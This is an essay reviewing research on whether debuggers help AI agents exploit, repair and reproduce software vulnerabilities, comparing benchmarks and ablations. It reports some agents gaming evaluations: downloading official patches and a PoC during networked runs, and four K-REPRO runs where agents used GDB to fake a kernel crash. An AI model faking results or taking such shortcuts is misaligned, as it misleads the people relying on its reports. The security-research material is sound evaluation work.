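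The kernel was the easiest target in SEC-bench Pro and the hardest in ExploitGym. Both benchmarks tested GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and took their kernel bugs from the same two public collections, so the difference is probably mainly due to what each benchmark asked the agent to do. An agent can crash the kernel with the right sequence of system calls, but to exploit it, the agent also has to predict what will be in memory that many other processes are using at the same time.

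Wang and colleagues give that as one of four reasons why kernel exploits are hard. Many kernel bugs are also race conditions whose timing the attacker can't fully control, and small differences in version or configuration can change how the kernel behaves. The fourth reason is that debugging is "severely constrained", because observing a running kernel requires a special setup and a kernel crash leaves little information. They attribute the wider success on ordinary programs partly to "richer tooling support". The experiment doesn't separate the four reasons, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from debugging.

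The researchers supplied no tools designed for vulnerability analysis or exploitation, and they acknowledge that such tools might raise the scores. The agents may still have been able to use a debugger. According to the paper's appendix, a proxy blocked most of the internet but let the agents install packages from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, and from Ubuntu's repositories, which include the debugger GDB. For ordinary programs and V8, the agent also had a compiled copy of the target to run GDB on. The appendix doesn't mention debuggers, say which packages the agents installed, or say whether the sandbox allowed one process to control another, which GDB needs, so it's unclear whether any agents used GDB.

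Time limits, early stopping and refusals also limited the scores. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. With six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept finding more exploits, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that the bug was not exploitable. They may sometimes have been right, since the researchers don't know whether every bug can be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

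ExploitGym scores have also risen, but less than CyberGym scores. According to noze, OpenAI had reported a score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra by September 2026.

### What a score can say about a missing tool

Agents can do some security tasks without being given a debugger. In SEC-bench Pro, Codex CLI solved most of the bugs with its default tools, which include no built-in debugger.

In the same study, Codex CLI solved 134 bugs with GPT-5.4 and 201 with GPT-5.5, under the same time limit and with the same tools. Debugger use may account for some of this gain, because a better model may also be better at using the shell, which could include starting GDB when it is useful. Lee and colleagues report the number of tool calls but not how many of them, if any, started a debugger.

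Comparing an agent that has a debugger in one paper with an agent that lacks one in another is unreliable, because a single model's scores can vary widely. In Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym paper, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13.4% of the tasks. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gave its score as 25.95%. Neowin doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the time limit, the instructions or the way of counting. For example, GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 of the ExploitGym paper's tasks, or 23.4%, but the 13.4% score leaves out 90 of those because it used the wrong vulnerability.

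The grading method can matter just as much. When Lee and colleagues regraded their SEC-bench Pro results with a rule like CyberGym's, which requires the patched program to run cleanly, the number of Linux bugs credited to GPT-5.5 fell from 106 to 52. Many of the rejected PoCs were valid, but the patched program still ended with an error, sometimes because the same input also triggered a related bug.

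Internet access can also distort the scores. In earlier runs with a network connection, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux bugs, but the logs showed agents downloading the official patches and, in one case, the original PoC. When Lee and colleagues repeated the Linux tests offline, GPT-5.5 solved 106. They had also changed the grading and the permissions, so the drop can't be attributed to the network alone.

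To measure what a debugger adds, researchers need to run the same model on the same tasks under the same limits, with and without a debugger. They also need to check the logs from both sets of runs to see whether the agent used one. The time limit needs thought too, because a debugger might save an agent hours of guessing, but the agent could also spend a whole two-hour limit stepping through code unrelated to the bug.

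The leading system solves 97.0% of CyberGym's 1,507 bugs, leaving only about 45, so a debugger could make little difference to its score even if it made the work much faster. Researchers could still use CyberGym to measure time and cost, or to test weaker models. ExploitGym leaves much more room for improvement.

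## Why are reading code and retrying often not enough?

Source code describes everything a program might do, and a crash report describes the moment it failed. An agent that only reads code and retries has to infer what the program did before the crash. This is often easy, but for some bugs, the source and the crash report contain very little that connects the failure to its cause. The agent may also learn nothing new from a failed patch.

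### The cause can be a long way from the crash

In the toy program, `average` crashed because of an earlier mistake in `clear_readings`. Real programs run far more code between the mistake and the crash. *PatchAgent* (Yu, Guo and colleagues) collected 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs and found that about 98% of the crashing runs executed more than ten million machine instructions. The stack trace from such a run lists only the functions still in progress at the crash, and in 78% of cases it had 35 entries or fewer.

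One example is a bug in wasm3, a WebAssembly interpreter. The function `GetOpInfo` calculates and returns a pointer past the end of a table. The invalid memory access happens only when the caller uses that pointer, so AddressSanitizer reports the error in the caller. By then `GetOpInfo` has returned, so it is missing from the stack trace.

A human expert fixed this bug by reading the code. The expert saw where the pointer came from, opened `GetOpInfo` and added a bounds check. A simple agent with equivalent tools never opened that function. It added a check in the wrong place and kept producing similar patches when the researchers reran it. The agent needed to look up one more function, which doesn't require a debugger.

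*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, that is harder to follow because it involves three functions. The first resets the parser's position to the start of a one-byte string, the second moves it back by one, and the third crashes when it reads from there. Codex searched for code that moved the position backwards, found the second function and patched it without opening the first. The patch handled some of the bad states but didn't ensure that the position never fell before the start of the string.

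Wang and colleagues blame missing dynamic information, but the sanitizer report had already named the file containing the first function, so Codex could have found that function by reading further.

They also ran PatchAgent, Yu and colleagues' repair system, ten times on each of the 178 bugs, and examined the 24 it never fixed. In nine cases it never looked at the right place. In another nine it looked at the right line but edited something else, and in the remaining six it stayed on the right line but couldn't write a working patch. A debugger might have helped with the first nine, but it's less obvious how one would have helped with the other 15.

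Bugs are also harder to notice before a crash when the events involved are far apart in time. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Codex and Claude Code tend to declare faulty code safe even when they can read the whole repository. They do worst on bugs that depend on the order of events.

### CVE-2022-1286: a stale entry in a cache

An indirect call runs whichever function a pointer refers to at that moment, rather than one named in the code, so the same line can run different functions at different times. Interpreters use indirect calls constantly because the functions they need to run depend on the script. Many also keep a cache of recently used methods (functions that belong to a class) to avoid looking them up again. The source code shows that the program checks the cache, but not what the cache contained during a run.

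CVE-2022-1286, a bug in the mruby interpreter, causes a crash in `vm.c`, the file that runs compiled scripts, but the mistake is in `class.c`. There, `mrb_remove_method` deletes a method from a class but leaves the old entry in the cache. The interpreter later finds that entry and tries to run a method that no longer exists. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-1286* (2022) classes the bug as a heap buffer overflow in versions before 3.2 that could let an attacker run code, and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

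The repair is one added line:

```c
if (h && mt_del(mrb, h, mid)) {      /* delete the method */
    mrb_mc_clear_by_class(mrb, c);   /* added: clear the cache */
```

PatchAgent failed to fix this bug with any of the five models that Yu and colleagues tried, all from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. It could view code, look up definitions and test a patch, but it couldn't inspect the running program. It started from the sanitizer report, which led it to `vm.c`, and reached this line:

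```c
recv = MRB_METHOD_FUNC(m)(mrb, recv);
```

This is an indirect call, and `m` describes the method to run. PatchAgent analysed the call correctly but got no further. It could look up how the program defines `m`, but not what `m` contained during the crash. `mrb_remove_method` had already returned, so it wasn't in the stack trace, and nothing on this line refers to it.

The published accounts differ slightly on what this line does. Yu and colleagues say that the indirect call goes to the function responsible for the bug, while Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *DebugHarness* that it runs the stale method. Both could be true, since the interpreter may run this line once to remove the method and again later to call it.

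Sun and colleagues also describe how an agent finds the bug with a debugger. The agent runs the PoC, stops just before the faulty call and prints `m`, which turns out to be an out-of-date entry from the method cache. This rules out an undersized buffer, the cause that the words "buffer overflow" suggest. The agent then uses watchpoints to trace the entry back through the run to the missing line in `class.c`.

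The last step takes some thought because a watchpoint catches writes, and this bug is a missing write. Running backwards with a watchpoint on the cache entry would lead to where the interpreter filled it, when the entry was still correct. To find the removal, the agent would also have to watch the class's method table and notice that the table had changed but the cache hadn't.

An agent could find this bug by reading the code, if it suspected the cache and checked every function that changes a method. The debugger helps by giving the agent a reason to suspect the cache. Sun and colleagues use the case to motivate their system, so it illustrates how a debugger can help but doesn't measure how often it does.

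### Some facts exist only while the program runs

In the toy program, the compiler placed `count` directly after `readings`. Other facts about memory don't exist until the program runs, such as a buffer size that depends on the input, or which object occupies a block that the program freed earlier.

*CodeMechanic* (2026) gives an example in which the crashing line only checks whether `CUR` is zero. To write a safe check, the agent needs to know where the buffer begins and ends, but the expressions that hold those limits don't appear in the surrounding 100 lines of code. The agent might find their names by reading other files, but it would still have to run the program to get their values.

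Access to a debugging tool didn't solve the problem by itself. When the model tried to look up the value of `CUR`, the tool couldn't find the symbol. `CUR` is a macro, an abbreviation that the compiler replaces with longer code, and the model didn't identify it as one.

### A failed attempt reveals little

After a failed patch, an agent may learn only that the program still crashes. This rules out that patch, but the agent can't tell from the crash alone whether it misidentified the cause or made a mistake in the code. PatchAgent produced 33,336 incorrect patches during its main evaluation. About 45% had syntax errors, which come with an error message. Another 49% failed the security test, and the rest broke the program's normal functions.

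Yu and colleagues noticed that the models often repeated the same idea with small variations, so they made PatchAgent show the model its earlier failures and tell it not to generate similar patches. On a sample of 75 bugs, PatchAgent repaired 77.3% with this feature and 70.7% without it. Part of the problem was therefore poor use of past attempts, which a scaffold can improve without a debugger.

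A successful attempt can be just as uninformative as a failed one. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 SEC-bench repair tasks, where a patch mainly has to stop the original crash. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the functions in the stack trace. For those tasks, 64% of the agent's patches changed a function in the trace and still passed.

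Another mruby bug, CVE-2022-1276, came from a wrong number in one condition in mruby's compiler. When a script passes 15 or more arguments to a method, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array, but it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the script then treated an ordinary value as an array and crashed.

The agent added a check at the crash site to confirm that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but similar code elsewhere could still crash. Worse, if the first argument was an array, the program would treat its contents as the whole list of arguments and continue with the wrong data. The patch resembles the one that made `average` return 0 in the toy program.

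Shen and colleagues then built a stricter benchmark of 213 tasks. The top three agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of them. Their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the patches also had to withstand related crashing inputs, and to roughly 50% when they had to preserve normal behaviour as well. A debugger could reveal some of the remaining faults, but so could better tests.

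### What agents use instead

Agents have several ways to get information from a run without a debugger:

| Substitute | What it recovers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Print statement | A value each time the program reaches a chosen line | The agent has to guess which line and value matter |
| Extra assertion (a check that stops the program if a condition is false) | The first chosen point at which the condition fails | The agent has to know what should be true |
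| Sanitizer report | The first illegal memory access it detects, with the call stack | A bad value goes unnoticed until it causes an illegal access |
| Small test script | Which inputs or settings trigger the failure | It shows little of what happens inside the program |

Print statements work well on the toy program. The agent prints `count` after each step in the main part of the program and sees it change from 10 to 0 during `clear_readings`. It then adds a print inside the loop and finds that the change happens on the eleventh pass. This takes two rebuilds and gives the same answer as the watchpoint. In a large program, the agent might need many more rounds of adding prints and rebuilding to find the change, whereas to use a watchpoint it only needs to know which memory to watch.

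In the libxml2 case, an assertion that the parser's position was never before the start of its buffer would have stopped the program in the second function, before the illegal read. But Codex had missed that rule, so it had no reason to add the assertion.

All four substitutes can fail on timing-sensitive bugs. Printing takes time and can change the order in which threads run, so a race condition may disappear when the agent adds a print statement. Assertions and sanitizers can have the same effect. A test script can run the program thousands of times until it fails, but the agent still needs a record of what happened in the run that failed. An ordinary debugger can also change the timing, so the advantage here comes from record and replay.

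Print statements and assertions require a new build for almost every question, which is a problem when rebuilds are slow. A debugger can answer many questions using one build. PatchAgent took about 29 to 45 minutes per bug on average, depending on the model, and spent 74% to 82% of that time checking patches. Those checks included the full functional tests, which an agent could skip when it only wanted to print a value.

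Without source code, an agent can't add print statements, assertions or sanitizers in the usual way, but it can still write test scripts that vary the input. It can also use a debugger, although the output is harder to interpret.

Print statements sometimes work better than a debugger. Compilers often rearrange or remove variables to make a program faster, and Sun and colleagues found that this could leave a debugger with missing values or imprecise line numbers, which misled their agent. A print statement forces the compiler to keep the value it prints. It would also have worked with the `CUR` macro, because the compiler expands macros before building the program.

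An agent can write its own analysis tool. In a third mruby bug, the compiler lengthened an instruction after setting a jump's destination. The jump then landed in the middle of the instruction, and the interpreter misread everything that followed. Codex wrote a small program to translate the compiled script into readable instructions, saw that the jump was one byte off and found the missing check that caused it. Wang and colleagues' repair system, which had traces of the functions that ran, only added a check where the program crashed. GDB could have displayed the same bytes, but it has no decoder for mruby's instruction format, so Codex would still have had to decode them.

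### Undo's test with a recording

Undo sells a record-and-replay debugger. *We Let AI Debug a GDB Crash* (Barisione) describes how an Undo engineer compared a recording with some of these substitutes on a use-after-free in GDB itself. A script turned on GDB's logging while GDB was temporarily sending its output to a short-lived object in memory. The logging code saved a pointer to that object so that it could restore the output later. By the time the user turned logging off, the object had been freed, and GDB crashed when it tried to print a message through the old pointer.

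Barisione tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-5 Codex. With an Undo recording and the tools to explore it, both agents found the cause of the crash on the first attempt, and again when Barisione repeated the test. The prompt didn't specify which commands had caused the crash.

In the second condition, the agents could add logging to GDB, rebuild it and run it again. They knew from the prompt that turning logging off caused the crash, but not that a startup script had turned it on. Both failed on the first attempt. Claude Code added a check for addresses that looked like those of temporary objects, which hid the symptom. It reached the correct explanation on the fourth attempt, after several hints from Barisione, who already knew the answer. Codex CLI came close on its first attempt but never got the explanation quite right, even with substantial hints.

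In the third condition, the agents could only read the source, but the prompt gave them the exact commands that caused the crash. Claude Code succeeded 20% of the time and Codex CLI 25%.

The recording also cost less than reruns. Claude Code's successful run with it cost $1.21. With logging, the first attempt failed after costing $2.05, and the total reached $7.96 by the end of the fourth. Reading the source cost only $0.39 but produced a wrong answer.

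The test covers a single bug, chosen by a company that sells the winning tool. Barisione doesn't say how many runs are behind each percentage, and Codex CLI's 0% with logging appears to come from one session, which took almost an hour and wasn't repeated by choice. The prompts also gave the agents different information in each condition. He didn't test the agents with an ordinary debugger, so the results don't show whether they needed a recording or could have found the bug with GDB and a watchpoint.

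## Does a debugger help agents repair vulnerabilities?

A debugger probably helps agents repair vulnerabilities. In the most direct test so far, published by Sun and colleagues in April 2026, a repair agent called DebugHarness fixed 179 of 200 vulnerabilities with a full set of debugging tools and 154 with none. They also reported much larger leads over other repair systems, but the debugger explains only part of those leads.

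### How DebugHarness works

DebugHarness starts with a program's source code, its test suite, a PoC and a sanitizer report. It reads the type of bug from the report and adds advice about that type to the model's instructions. For an overflow on the stack, where functions keep their local variables, it advises the model to find the bad write and run the program backwards in rr to see how the index or copy length outgrew the buffer. For a use-after-free, it advises the model to inspect the heap, the area from which a program requests memory as it runs, and trace the order of events. It also instructs the model to state a hypothesis about the cause and test it before editing any code.

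The model then works in a loop. At each turn it can look up source code through a language server or send commands to GDB, rr or pwndbg, a GDB add-on that displays heap contents in a more readable form. If it steps too far, it can go back with rr instead of restarting the program.

Raw memory dumps can quickly fill a model's context window, so DebugHarness lets the model write short Python scripts that process the output first. A script might count the corrupted blocks in a heap or follow a chain of pointers, and it returns only the result to the model.

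After the model identifies a likely cause, it writes a patch. DebugHarness corrects any wrong line numbers in the patch, recompiles the program, and runs the PoC and the test suite. If something fails, the model gets a summary of the errors and tries again, up to 75 turns or $1 per bug. The model can also write a patch before fully confirming its hypothesis, and these checks are then the main test of that hypothesis.

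Sun and colleagues ran DebugHarness on all 200 repair tasks in SEC-bench with three models. It fixed 179 bugs (89.5%) with DeepSeek-V3.2 at an average cost of $0.09 per bug, 185 (92.5%) with Gemini 3 Flash at $0.64, and 189 (94.5%) with GLM-5 at $0.17. Each model fixed a few bugs that the other two missed, and together they fixed 97.5%. Most successful repairs took 30 turns or fewer, and the chance of success dropped sharply after 40 turns.

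### What happened when the researchers removed the debugger

Sun and colleagues ran an ablation with DeepSeek-V3.2 in which they removed some of the tools. The agent fixed 164 bugs (82.0%) with GDB but not rr or pwndbg, and 154 (77.0%) with no debugger. With the full set of tools, it fixed 25 more bugs than with no debugger, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. GDB accounts for ten of those fixes, and rr and pwndbg together account for the other 15. The researchers didn't remove rr and pwndbg separately, so it's unclear which mattered more.

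The version of the agent without a debugger still had the language server and the advice on bug types. It presumably also kept the final checks, so it could learn something from running the program. Some of the advice refers to rr by name, and the researchers presumably rewrote it for this version. If they didn't, the agent was told to use a tool it lacked, which could have lowered its score.

Sun and colleagues checked the differences with Pearson's chi-squared test, which estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap between two independent groups. The statistic was 11.21 when comparing the full version with the one without a debugger, and 4.60 when comparing it with the GDB-only version. Both exceed 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. But the groups weren't independent, because every version attempted the same 200 bugs.

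McNemar's test is more suitable for paired results like these. It uses only the bugs that one version fixed and the other didn't. If *b* is the number that only the first version fixed and *c* is the number that only the second fixed, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). For the full version against no debugger, *b* − *c* is 179 − 154 = 25. The full version missed only 21 bugs, so *c* can't be more than 21 and *b* can't be more than 46. Even in that worst case, the statistic is 625 / 67, or about 9.3, so the main result still holds under this test.

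The ten-bug gap between GDB and no debugger is less certain. Sun and colleagues compared each reduced version only with the full one. Applying their test to this gap gives a statistic of about 1.5, well below the threshold for significance. McNemar's test could give a higher or lower figure, depending on how many bugs both versions fixed. The ablation is fairly good evidence for the whole toolset but weak evidence for plain GDB, the debugger an agent is most likely to find in a sandbox.

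Debugging didn't noticeably change how many turns a successful repair took. The agent spent about 11% of its total time interacting with the debugging tools.

### Which bugs benefited

In Sun and colleagues' tests, removing the more advanced debugging features lowered the success rate most for null-pointer bugs, in which a program tries to use a pointer that doesn't point to anything. The rate for those fell from 90.8% to 70.8%. Sun and colleagues say the largest drop was for use-after-free bugs, but their figures show a smaller one, from 86.7% to 70.6%. A drop is plausible for use-after-free bugs, since the agent needs to know when the program freed the memory and what happened to it afterwards. Success also fell from 92.9% to 84.7% for heap overflows and from 66.7% to 53.3% for memory leaks, but did not fall much for stack overflows.

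The result for null-pointer bugs is surprising because other agents have fixed them easily. PatchAgent, Yu and colleagues' repair system, which has no debugger, fixed all 23 in its test set using GPT-4o. Many such bugs can be fixed just by checking that the pointer is valid.

The two use-after-free percentages should describe the same set of bugs, but no set of fewer than 80 bugs can produce both. For example, 86.7% fits 13 out of 15, and 70.6% fits 12 out of 17. A benchmark of 200 bugs is unlikely to contain 80 of this type, so either the two sets differed or one of the figures is wrong. If the sets were as small as 15 or 17, a difference of a few bugs could explain the drop.

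Agents could fix five bugs only without a debugger. Most involved the compiler optimisations described in the previous section. Sun and colleagues suggest turning off some optimisations or disabling the debugger for heavily optimised code.

### Is a debugger "strictly necessary"?

Sun and colleagues conclude that interactive debugging is "strictly necessary" for agents to repair real memory-safety bugs on their own. Their ablation contradicts this, since the agent fixed 77% of the bugs without interactive debugging.

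The full version fixed at least 30 bugs that the no-debugger version missed (the net gain of 25, plus at least five to offset those that only the no-debugger version fixed). This doesn't show the weaker claim that some bugs require a debugger, because the agent might have fixed them without one on a second try, with a better model, or by adding print statements.

The comparison with other systems doesn't settle whether a debugger helps either, because Sun and colleagues took their baseline figures from *VulnResolver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead of running the other systems themselves. The table gives the number of bugs each figure is based on.

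| System | Bugs tested | Bugs fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenHands | 80 | 16 (20.0%) |
| Aider | 80 | 16 (20.0%) |
| SWE-agent | 80 | 30 (37.5%) |
| PatchAgent | 80 | 46 (57.5%) |
| VulnResolver | 80 | 60 (75.0%) |
| VulnResolver | 200 | 135 (67.5%) |
| DebugHarness, no debugger | 200 | 154 (77.0%) |
| DebugHarness, all tools | 200 | 179 (89.5%) |

DebugHarness's lead over PatchAgent is 32 points. In the ablation, the debugging tools account for 12.5 of those, which leaves 19.5 for everything else. Sun and colleagues, who built DebugHarness on PatchAgent's design, attribute the remainder to their advice on bug types. That may be partly right, but the two systems also attempted different sets of bugs, a sample of 80 for PatchAgent and all 200 for DebugHarness. The models differed slightly too, because Zhang and colleagues used an experimental release of DeepSeek-V3.2.

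It's hard to correct for the difference in bugs. VulnResolver did better on the sample than on the full set of 200, but a stripped-down version of it fixed about 49% of both. The comparison between DebugHarness and VulnResolver is fairer because both were tested on the full set. The 67.5% that Sun and colleagues quote for VulnResolver is its score on all 200 bugs, although they describe all the baseline results as coming from the sample. On the full set, DebugHarness led VulnResolver by 22 points with its debugging tools and by 9.5 without them.

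### Getting runtime information without a debugger

VulnResolver gets runtime information without a debugger. One of its two agents reads the code and collects what seems relevant. The other inserts assertions, runs the PoC and checks which ones fail. It then adds better assertions as it works backwards from the crash. On average, it ran the PoC about six times per bug.

In the toy program, such an agent might first add an assertion just before the division that `count` isn't zero. When that failed, it could put the same assertion before and after the call to `clear_readings`. The first would pass and the second would fail, which would narrow the search to that function.

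Zhang and colleagues measured what each agent contributed on the 80-bug sample. The basic system fixed 48.8% of the bugs. Adding the code-reading agent raised this to 61.3%, and adding the assertion-writing agent as well raised it to 75.0%. The assertion-writing agent thus added almost 14 points, slightly more than the debugging tools added to DebugHarness. However, this agent could also read code, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the source rather than from the assertions.

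The sample included 12 bugs in mruby, the interpreter with the stale cache entry. PatchAgent fixed four of them and VulnResolver fixed ten. VulnResolver repeatedly runs the program to test its guesses, so Sun and colleagues' description of its reasoning as largely static is misleading. The more relevant difference is that it has to rebuild the program for each new set of checks.

PatchAgent relies much more on reading code, and its only runtime information is the sanitizer report and the results of its patch tests. Even so, Yu and colleagues reported that it fixed 164 of the 178 bugs in their own collection (92.1%), counting a bug as fixed if any of five models succeeded. The best single model, Claude 3 Opus, fixed 84.8%. PatchAgent also fixed eight of ten bugs disclosed after the training cutoff of the model used in that test, so it wasn't just repeating memorised patches.

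Some of PatchAgent's success came from automatically correcting simple mistakes, such as the wrong line numbers that models often give when they ask for code or write a patch. In the 75-bug test mentioned in the previous section, turning this feature off cut its success rate from 77.3% to 38.7%. This effect isn't directly comparable to the one in the DebugHarness ablation, which used different models and bugs, but it shows how much a scaffold can matter even without a debugger. DebugHarness uses PatchAgent's method for correcting patches, and its version without a debugger presumably did too.

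### VulDebugger: what should the program's state have been?

A debugger can show that a variable is 0, but the agent still has to work out whether it should be. In *Agent That Debugs*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to make this easier with a repair agent called VulDebugger. It gives the model a "crash-free constraint", a condition that must hold at the crash site for the program not to crash. For a division, the condition is that the divisor isn't zero. For a memory access, it might be that the pointer stays within its allocated block.

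VulDebugger derives these conditions from the sanitizer's checks and translates them into plain English, because GPT-4 misread one in its original notation. The model then chooses a line at which to pause the program, works out what the condition implies for the program's state at that line, and compares this with the actual values in LLDB. If they conflict, it repeats the process earlier in the run. Once the model has an explanation, a second agent writes the patch from a summary of the findings.

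CVE-2016-3623, a division by zero in the image library libtiff, shows how a debugger can lead to a better repair. The divisor was already zero when the program entered the function that crashed. The agent checked the caller, where the divisor was also zero, and then the caller's caller, where it found the code that had set the value. It added its check there instead of just before the division.

All three functions were in the call stack at the crash, which made this case easier than the toy program, where `clear_readings` is missing from the stack. VulDebugger's debugging commands can run the program, pause it at a given line and print a value, but they don't include watchpoints or reverse execution. Without those, the model would have to guess which lines to inspect to find the overwrite.

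Pausing at the right line may not be enough, either. In another libtiff bug, CVE-2016-10094, VulDebugger paused the first time the program reached the chosen line, but the crash happened on a later pass. The values at that pause didn't match those expected at the crash, and VulDebugger wrongly concluded that a variable was uninitialised. Similarly, a breakpoint on line 6 of the toy program would first stop when `i` is 0 and the write is harmless, ten passes before the faulty write.

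Liu and colleagues tested VulDebugger on 50 real vulnerabilities from 14 C projects and on 25 small examples from Juliet, a collection of test programs with deliberate bugs. They compared it with VulRepair, an older model trained specifically to repair vulnerabilities; AutoCodeRover, an agent that searches source code; and GPT-4o on its own. VulDebugger and AutoCodeRover both used GPT-4o. A bug counted as fixed if any of three attempts succeeded.

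| System | Real bugs fixed (of 50) | Juliet bugs fixed (of 25) |
|---|---:|---:|
| VulRepair | 2 (4%) | 5 (20%) |
| GPT-4o alone | 8 (16%) | 20 (80%) |
| AutoCodeRover | 14 (28%) | – |
| VulDebugger | 30 (60%) | 24 (96%) |

VulDebugger fixed more than twice as many of the real bugs as AutoCodeRover, which had neither the debugger nor the crash-free constraints. Without the constraints and the instructions for using them, VulDebugger fixed 22 of the real bugs (44%), still eight more than AutoCodeRover. The debugger may account for some of those eight, but the researchers never tested VulDebugger with only the debugger removed, so their results can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the scaffold.

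The constraints sometimes did harm. The model could fix three bugs only without them, because the compiler had optimised away the variable in the constraint. The model couldn't check its value and either gave up or investigated something else.

The choice of bugs also favours the method. Liu and colleagues included only C programs that compiled in under two minutes and for which they could extract a constraint. VulDebugger needs a PoC that crashes the program, so it can't handle bugs that produce wrong results without a crash.

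Fourteen of the 50 bugs were also in Yu and colleagues' collection, which allows a rough comparison. VulDebugger fixed 11 of them. PatchAgent fixed all 14 without a debugger, so a debugger wasn't essential for any of them. This doesn't show that PatchAgent is the better system, because it had up to 15 attempts at each bug and possibly a choice of models.

### A passing patch may still be wrong

Liu and colleagues compared each successful patch with the developers' own and judged 19 of VulDebugger's 30 to be equivalent in meaning. The other 11 stopped the PoC but used different logic, so they may or may not have been correct. Sun and colleagues report only how many patches passed SEC-bench's automated checks, which can accept a patch that hides a bug.

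Later work suggests this problem is common. *P2Patch* (2026) tested 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs and found that in 41% of runs, an automated attacker could get past patches that had already passed validation. For 153 of Yu and colleagues' 178 bugs, Codex with GPT-5.2 produced patches that passed every automated check, including 12 hours of fuzzing. Wang and colleagues asked people with security research experience to review the patches, and the reviewers judged that 34 of the 153 treated only the symptom.

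The same study provides limited evidence that runtime information can improve patches in ways that pass rates don't measure. Wang and colleagues' own system, Kumushi, has no interactive debugger, but it records which functions run in many variations of the crash and gives the model the 20 most suspicious. Kumushi passed the automated checks on 152 bugs, one fewer than Codex, but only 23 of its patches treated just the symptom. On the 144 bugs where both systems passed, reviewers who didn't know which system had written each patch preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and rated the rest equal.

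Kumushi's instructions also included advice on writing good patches, which Codex didn't get, so the function lists may not fully explain Kumushi's better results. Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per bug, compared with $0.86 for Codex.

A similar review of DebugHarness's patches could lower or raise the estimate of the debugger's effect. Some of the 25 extra fixes might be superficial. But for bugs that the agent fixed both with and without a debugger, it may have written better patches with one, and the ablation would have counted both patches equally.

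## Does a debugger help agents reproduce and confirm vulnerabilities?

Removing the debugger made almost no difference to an agent that reproduced known bugs in the Linux kernel. In ordinary programs, agents wrote more proofs of concept when they could see which parts of the code their inputs had reached, but that information didn't come from a debugger. Agents confirmed far more bugs in commercial Windows software when they had a set of tools that included a debugger, but the study didn't test how much the debugger itself contributed.

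### Kernel bugs, starting from the patch

Linux kernel security patches often take dozens of days to reach the separate versions that distributions such as Ubuntu and Android maintain. A PoC would help the distributions' developers check whether their kernels are still vulnerable, but kernel patches don't have to come with one. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called K-REPRO to see how often a language model could write the PoC from the patch alone.

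K-REPRO builds the kernel as it was just before the patch and runs it in a virtual machine with a sanitizer for kernel memory turned on. The model has up to ten hours to write a program that crashes this kernel, and it can't search the internet for an existing proof of concept.

The model has four groups of tools. The first lets it browse the kernel's source code and look up where a function is defined or used. The second starts and restarts the virtual machine from a snapshot, and compiles and uploads each new PoC. The third runs commands inside the machine and returns their output and the kernel's messages. The fourth connects GDB to the running kernel, so the model can set breakpoints, read registers and memory, or send any other GDB command.

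A paused kernel doesn't respond to commands, so a model could easily mistake a breakpoint for a hang and restart the machine. K-REPRO prevents this by detecting when the kernel has stopped at a breakpoint and blocking the third group of tools until it resumes.

In a February 2026 study, Pu and colleagues tested K-REPRO on 100 bugs from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for exploiting the Linux kernel, so every bug in the set is known to be exploitable. They ran GPT-5.1 Codex Max with extra-high reasoning ("XHigh") and GPT-5.1 Codex with medium reasoning ("Medium") through Codex CLI. XHigh reproduced 56 bugs, averaging $4.02 and 19 minutes per bug. Medium reproduced 47, took longer and cost slightly more.

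### How the agents used GDB

XHigh set breakpoints in 62 of the 100 cases and Medium in 60. The kernel stopped at one or more of them in 59 of XHigh's cases and 54 of Medium's. The agents inspected variables about five times per case but used only three stepping commands in all 200 runs. They mostly used GDB to stop at a chosen place and look at a few values, as they could with print statements, but without a rebuild.

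XHigh also set breakpoints in 29 of its 44 failed runs, and the kernel reached at least one in each of those 29. The agents got to the relevant code but couldn't trigger the bug. Pu and colleagues conclude that reaching the code usually isn't the obstacle in kernel reproduction.

Much of this debugging happened because the instructions encouraged it. K-REPRO's instructions normally include advice to form hypotheses and check them against evidence. When the researchers removed this advice, XHigh set breakpoints in 21 cases instead of 62, and Medium in 9 instead of 60. The drop was proportionally largest in successful runs, where the number with breakpoints fell from 33 to 5 for XHigh and from 38 to 1 for Medium. Without the advice, the agents mostly used GDB when they were stuck.

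In four cases, the agent used GDB to fake a crash by altering the kernel's memory or calling kernel functions directly. The kernel did crash, but the proof of concept hadn't caused it. Pu and colleagues marked these cases as failures and added rules to detect the same trick in their other runs. An agent that can write to a program's memory can make almost any program crash, so a crash is good evidence of a vulnerability only if it also happens when the debugger isn't interfering.

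### What happened without GDB

To measure what GDB contributed, Pu and colleagues removed the debugging tools and every mention of them in the instructions. They also told the agent not to install or run a debugger by other means, and checked the logs to confirm that it hadn't. This avoids a problem with many "no debugger" conditions, in which the agent could have started GDB from the shell.

XHigh reproduced one bug fewer without GDB, and Medium reproduced the same number as before. The researchers also tested several other changes, one at a time:

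| Change to K-REPRO | XHigh (of 100) | Medium (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 56 | 47 |
| None, second run | 52 | – |
| No GDB | 55 | 47 |
| No advice on forming and testing hypotheses | 50 | 46 |
| No command-line tools for specific parts of the kernel | 46 | 50 |
| No commit message with the patch | 39 | 36 |

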